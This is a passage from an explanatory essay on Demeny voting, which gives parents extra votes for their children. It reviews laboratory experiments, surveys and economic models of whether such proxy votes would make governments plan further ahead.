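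Jess Riedel raised this kind of problem in a 2020 blog post about John and MacAskill's chapter. He drew on public choice, the field that uses economics to study how voters, politicians and officials pursue their own interests. Riedel asked how groups with short-term interests would try to capture the proposed research institutes. He also asked what would make members of a citizens' assembly serve future people without enforcement or feedback, and whether opponents would use the impact statements to delay projects for ordinary short-term reasons. John replied that the assembly would rely on the concern for future people that nearly everyone has. He found the question about impact statements the hardest, and agreed that people had often used environmental assessments to block projects on spurious grounds.

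*Liberalism Forever* (2026) makes the broader complaint that longtermist analyses sometimes give too little weight to economics, public choice, political science and law.

Riedel's question about enforcement applies to parents too. Because the ballot is secret, nobody can check whether a mother voted for her child's future or for a tax cut next year. By the time the child can judge the results, the politicians responsible may have retired.

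But Demeny voting might last longer than other reforms. Israel had a commissioner for future generations from 2001 to 2006, and Hungary had one from 2008 to 2012. John and MacAskill think these cases suggest that powerful institutions for the future are still too partisan to survive a change of government. Parents could use their new votes to defend Demeny voting against repeal, though they could do this even if it failed to make governments plan ahead.

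John's own proposal, meant to give people a reason to look further ahead, is an advisory assembly of citizens under about 40, chosen by lot. Thirty years later, a new assembly would set the members' pension bonuses according to how well their advice had turned out. Its members would know that a third assembly would judge them in turn, so each group would have a reason to consider people living 60 or more years ahead. This would provide the accountability that a parent's ballot lacks, but only if members trusted a future government to pay their bonuses. Doubts about such promises were one of the main reasons people in Jacobs and Matthews's study opposed long-term investment.

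## What experiments, surveys and economic models have found

Because no country lets parents vote for their children today, researchers have studied the idea through laboratory games, online votes and economic models. In the experiments, giving people extra votes did little to shift their choices toward the future. The models mostly predict that Demeny voting would make people better off in the long run.

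### How people use a vote meant for someone else

Most of the experiments come from economists at Kochi University of Technology in Japan. In the first, Kamijo, Hizen and Saijo (2015), in *Hearing the Voice of Future Generations*, put 111 students into groups of three. Two players represented the present generation and voted on how to divide some money, while the third represented the future generation and had no vote. The voters could choose 700 yen each for themselves and 300 for the future player, 500 for everyone, or 300 each for themselves and 700 for the future player. About half of the students played for double these amounts. At first, each voter had one vote. Then one of them received a second vote and was asked to cast it on behalf of the future generation.

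Of the 37 students who received a second vote, 30 had chosen the selfish division when they had only one. Sixteen of these 30 cast both votes for it, and the other 14 gave at least one vote to a division that treated the future player better. Men cast both votes selfishly more often than women (12 of 21 men, 4 of 16 women). This gives some support to Ringen's idea of giving the child's vote to the mother, although these students were voting on behalf of a stranger.

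*Voting on Behalf of a Future Generation* (Kamijo, Hizen and colleagues, 2019) used a simpler choice and a larger sample of 321 students. The two voters could give all three players 500 yen, or take 600 each and leave the future player 300. Before learning their roles, all the students stated how they would vote in each role. The researchers told 162 of them that the second vote was for the future generation, and gave the other 159 no reason for it.

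| Percentage of votes for the equal split | Second vote unexplained | Second vote explained |
|---|---|---|
| Both voters have one vote | 35 | 37 |
| Single-ballot voter, when the other has two | 30 | 38 |
| Two-ballot voter, own vote | 31 (both votes) | 31 |
| Two-ballot voter, proxy vote | – | about 70 |

Many voters used their two votes differently, contrary to Rhys Southan's prediction. Among the students who heard the explanation, about 70 percent of proxy votes but only 31 percent of own votes went to the equal split, so at least 39 percent of these students must have voted differently with each. Across all three votes, support for the equal split rose from 37 percent to about 46 percent. But being generous cost each voter only 100 yen, less than a US dollar.

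In *Does Voting Solve the Intergenerational Sustainability Dilemma?*, Katsuki and Hizen (2020) had 144 students play in groups of three, with each group standing for one of six successive generations. The first group chose between 3,600 yen and 2,700 yen to share. Whenever a group took the larger amount, both amounts fell by 900 yen for the next group. If the first three groups all did so, the fourth could take 900 yen or nothing.

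Katsuki and Hizen combined the students' votes at random in a computer simulation. Groups took the smaller, sustainable amount 9 percent of the time when each member had one vote. This rose to 15 percent when one member had a proxy vote for later groups, and to 17 percent when all three did. The students cast about half of their proxy votes for the sustainable option, a larger share than of their own votes, but too few to change most results.

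An earlier experiment with the same game used ten minutes of face-to-face discussion instead of voting. Groups made the sustainable choice 28 percent of the time, and 60 percent when one member was told to negotiate for later groups. Speaking for future people in a discussion therefore seems to have influenced groups much more than voting on their behalf, which is more encouraging for John and MacAskill's citizens' assembly than for extra votes.

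These games are closer to tests of a future-generations vote than of Demeny voting, because the players were acting for strangers.

### What happens to everyone else's votes

Single-ballot voters would still be a majority in many places under Demeny voting, so a small change in how they vote could cancel the effect of the extra votes. In the 2015 experiment, 18 of the students who became single-ballot voters had first chosen one of the two divisions that were better for the future player. Ten of them switched to the selfish division once the other voter had two votes. None of the 19 who had first chosen the selfish division made the opposite switch. However, every student voted under the ordinary rule first, so some may have switched only because they were choosing a second time.

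The 2019 experiment varied the order. When students did not know why the other voter had two votes, support for the equal split among single-ballot voters fell from 35 to 30 percent, a borderline statistically significant change. Support barely changed when they knew the reason. After adjusting for other differences between the two groups, Kamijo and colleagues estimated that the explanation made single-ballot voters 10 to 12 percentage points more likely to choose the equal split.

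The fall contradicts a standard theory of voting, which holds that people vote partly to express their values and do so more freely when they give up less by it. When both players have one vote, voting for the equal split lowers a player's chance of an extra 100 yen by 50 percentage points, so it costs 50 yen on average. If the other player has two votes and casts them together, a single vote can't change the result, so voting for the equal split costs nothing. Under the theory, single-ballot voters should then have become more generous, but they became slightly less so. Kamijo and colleagues suggest that these voters may have resented having less power. Explaining the purpose of the second vote may have helped because it made the equal split look more likely to win, and people like to back the likely winner.

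A parental plural vote could provoke the same resentment as the unexplained vote, whereas single-ballot voters may accept a parental proxy vote because it comes with a reason. In a related 2023 laboratory experiment, listed in Kamijo's project report, Hizen, Kamijo and Tamura studied how an existing majority votes when excluded minorities gain votes.

If the 2019 percentages are applied to the invented town of 200 parents, 580 other adults and 220 children, the equal split would lose with or without Demeny voting. Demeny voting would raise support for it from 37 percent to 44 percent if the townspeople voted like the students who heard the explanation, but lower it from 35 percent to 30 percent if they voted like the students who heard none.

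*Proxy Voting for Future Generations* (2023) reports a similar game with 54 members of the public visiting the university's annual festival. The selfish option gave each voter 1,400 yen and the future player 600, the equal option gave everyone 1,000, and the generous option gave each voter 600 and the future player 1,400. With one vote each, participants cast 17 of 36 votes (47 percent) for the equal or generous options. With proxy votes, they cast 28 of 54 (52 percent) for those options, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Five of the 18 proxy votes went to the selfish option. Among voters who still had only one vote, two of the six who had chosen the equal option switched to the selfish one, and both who had chosen the generous option switched to another.

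### Do parents care more about the future?

The researchers at the festival gave second votes to parents of children under the voting age before anyone else. Eight of the 11 parents who received one cast it for the equal or generous option, but only five cast their own vote that way. Like the students, some parents took the request seriously even when their own vote was selfish.

Older participants were more future-friendly than younger ones, but parents were less so than non-parents of the same age. The comparison between parents and non-parents involves very few people, because all the parents were 36 or older and only six of the non-parents with a vote were that old. The future players were also strangers to the parents, so the game could not show how parents vote on behalf of their own children.

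An online experiment by Kamijo, Tamura and Hizen, published in 2020, asked parents to vote on behalf of their own children. According to Kamijo's slides, 2,000 people each received 100 yen and named an amount to donate to non-profit organisations working for future generations. Everyone in a group then gave the group's median amount. Half of the participants had a child under 18. The slides describe the other half only as having no child under 18, but Kamijo's project report describes all 2,000 as parents. If the report is right, the comparison group was parents of adult children, not childless people.

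Half of each group voted under the ordinary rule and half under a proxy rule, which let parents of minors name a second donation amount on behalf of their children. Average donations were lower under the proxy rule. People without young children named about the same amount under both rules, but parents named a smaller amount in their own vote under the proxy rule, and an even smaller one when voting for their children.

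The change came from mothers. Under the ordinary rule, women with a child under 18 offered about 12 yen more than other women, after adjusting for income, education, age and other differences. This gap almost disappeared under the proxy rule. Among men, neither having young children nor the voting rule made a significant difference.

Kamijo suggests that a mother voting under the ordinary rule thinks of children and the future in general, while a proxy ballot draws her attention to her own child, who would be better off keeping the money. Alternatively, parents may have expected their children to be selfish. In either case, a low proxy donation could faithfully represent the child. The result is therefore a bigger problem for longtermists than for people who want children represented. It also weakens one reason for giving votes to parents, since the mothers were most generous when nobody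 asked them to act for their children.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is also inconclusive. *Reducing the Power of Childless Cat Ladies?*, a post on the Oxford philosophy blog Practical Ethics, reviews research on whether becoming a parent makes people care more about the environment. Some studies found that parents were more concerned but did little or nothing extra, and others found that they were less willing to act. The post concludes that any overall effect is extremely weak. Parents have less time and money to spare, and may prefer to help their own children get ahead, for example by paying for a private school.

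One result does favour the longtermist case. In another online experiment, described in Kamijo's project report, people voted on specific economic policies. Proxy voting led them to take a longer view of when those policies should achieve their goals, but it did not change which policies they preferred.

### Who would accept the rule?

In December 2011, Vaithianathan, Aoki and Sbai (2013), in *Support for Franchise Extension for Children*, surveyed about 2,060 people in Japan, where the voting age was then 20. Opposition to Demeny voting depended heavily on whether people stood to gain votes:

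| Respondents | Percentage opposed |
|---|---|
| At least one child under 20 | 32 |
| No children | 56 |
| All children 20 or older | 68 |

These groups also differ in age and outlook, so Vaithianathan and colleagues used regression discontinuity, which compares people just on either side of a cut-off. Parents would receive an extra vote if their youngest child was 19, but not if that child had just turned 20. Parents on either side of this cut-off are probably similar in other ways, so a sudden jump in opposition at 20 would suggest that losing the extra vote caused it. The researchers estimated that opposition jumped from 29 to 59 percent.

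The jump is large, but its timing is less clear. A break at age 21 fitted the data almost as well as one at 20, so other changes around that age, such as children leaving home, could explain part of the jump.

Besides self-interest, policy priorities appeared to influence people's views of the rule. Among people who would receive no extra vote, those who named education or child support as a top priority were about 9 percentage points less likely to oppose it, although the statistical evidence was weak.

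The survey probably exaggerates overall support. The researchers asked how Japan should implement Demeny voting, offered five ways of doing so and listed opposition as the sixth answer. They counted everyone who chose one of the first five as a supporter. The respondents were also younger than the Japanese population.

Arguments about fairness may not win over the people who would lose influence. Béla Janky, a researcher at the Hungarian Academy of Sciences, presented arguments for intergenerational justice in an online survey of 1,000 people. The arguments made younger voters more sensitive to the political rights of the young, but did not make middle-aged and older people more willing to accept reforms such as extra votes for families.

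### What the economic models predict

Economists can use models to trace the effects of a voting rule over generations. Bonatti and Lorenzetti's model divides people into children, working young adults and retired old adults. Young adults earn wages and decide how much to spend and save and how many children to have. Old adults live on the income from their savings and any government transfers.

In each period, the government sets taxes on wages and on income from savings, and pays a subsidy for each child. It tries to maximise the average wellbeing of living adults, weighted by their votes. The weight it gives young adults is:

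(young adults + *d* × children) ÷ (young adults + *d* × children + old adults)

Here *d* is the number of votes per child, which is 0 today and 1 under full Demeny voting. In a society with 100 people in each age group, full Demeny voting would raise the weight on young adults from 50 percent to 67 percent.

The rest of the argument follows from this change:

1. The government taxes the old more heavily and leaves young adults with more income.
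2. Young adults spend part of the extra income on themselves, save part and have more children.
3. Their savings give the next generation of workers more capital, which raises output and wages.
4. In the long run, people can expect a better life overall, though not necessarily a richer old age.

People who are already old when the rule begins are worse off because they pay higher taxes and die before the benefits arrive. Bonatti and Lorenzetti therefore expect them to oppose it. The pattern of opposition in the Japanese survey fits this prediction.

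*Changing Demography by Changing Democracy* (Boffa, Reggiani and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that distinguishes parents from non-parents. In the model, citizens vote on how to divide a budget between a public good that benefits people now and an investment that makes today's newborns more productive later. An earlier version, *Enfranchising Children Through Proxy Voting* (2022), gave education as the main example of such investment. The 2026 version mentions early childhood programmes and universal child care.

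Economists have used a probabilistic voting model to study Demeny voting. In this model, voters also care about things other than policy, such as a candidate's personality, so politicians cannot be certain of anyone's vote. A promise to a group makes its members somewhat more likely to support the politician, and it wins more votes when the group has more votes to cast. In the model, giving parents votes to cast for their children therefore pushes politicians towards spending on children.

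Boffa and colleagues describe Demeny voting as a commitment device. Someone deciding whether to have a child today may worry that a later government will cut child care. If parents hold more votes, such cuts become less likely, so people have more children. Non-parents lose some of the public goods they wanted now. They benefit overall only if they gain more from a larger or more productive workforce than they lose, which happens in the model under some conditions but not all.

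Grechyna and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Fertility and Welfare Under Demeny Voting*, find that the effect on welfare depends on the birth rate. In the 2024 version of their paper, any extra spending on raising children leaves less for pensions. Compared with the present franchise, giving children votes makes every age group better off when fertility is low and worse off when it is high, because fertility determines how many workers support each pensioner. When they fitted the model to family sizes in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, they found that all generations would gain in most member countries.

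This contradicts Bonatti and Lorenzetti's prediction that the old would lose at first. If Grechyna and Vaithianathan are right, older voters in countries with few births have a selfish reason to accept Demeny voting, although the surveys suggest that many do not think so.

The size of any effect also depends on how much the extra votes shift the balance between age groups. Sanderson and Scherbov, cited by Vaithianathan and colleagues, calculated that Demeny voting would reduce the pension-age share of Japan's voters in 2050 from 46.4 percent to 39.8 percent. If the new electorate then raised the pension age, that share would fall to 28.9 percent.

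### Why the models are more hopeful than the experiments

The models and experiments reach different results partly because they depend on parents behaving in different ways. In Bonatti and Lorenzetti's model, young adults care about their own spending and how many children they have, but not about how well those children live later. The long-run gains would follow even if parents cast every vote selfishly, because the gains come from moving income to people who save part of it. The selfish proxy votes at Kochi therefore do not undermine this model.

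One weakness of the model is that all its young adults are alike, so it includes no childless young people who might resent their neighbours' extra votes. Another is that the government must balance its budget in every period, so it cannot leave debts to later generations.

Boffa and colleagues' result depends on parents using their extra power to support investment in children. The donation experiment casts some doubt on this, but giving money to a charity for future generations is not much like voting for child care, which benefits a parent's own family within a few years. A mother who chooses a smaller donation on her child's behalf might still vote for better nurseries. Grechyna and Vaithianathan compare electorates with and without children as voters, so applying their result to Demeny voting requires a stronger assumption about parents. Parents' ballots would produce the same policies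 as children's own votes only if parents voted in their children's interests.

The experiments are a harder test of the longtermist hope that parents will make sacrifices for people outside their families, but they are far from real elections. Most of the laboratory participants were students, the sums were small and there were no parties or campaigns. Voting generously in a group of three can also cost real money, whereas in a national election it costs a parent almost nothing because a single vote almost never decides the result. Parents might therefore vote more generously in an election than in the games, but the single-ballot voters in the 2019 experiment became less generous when their votes mattered less.
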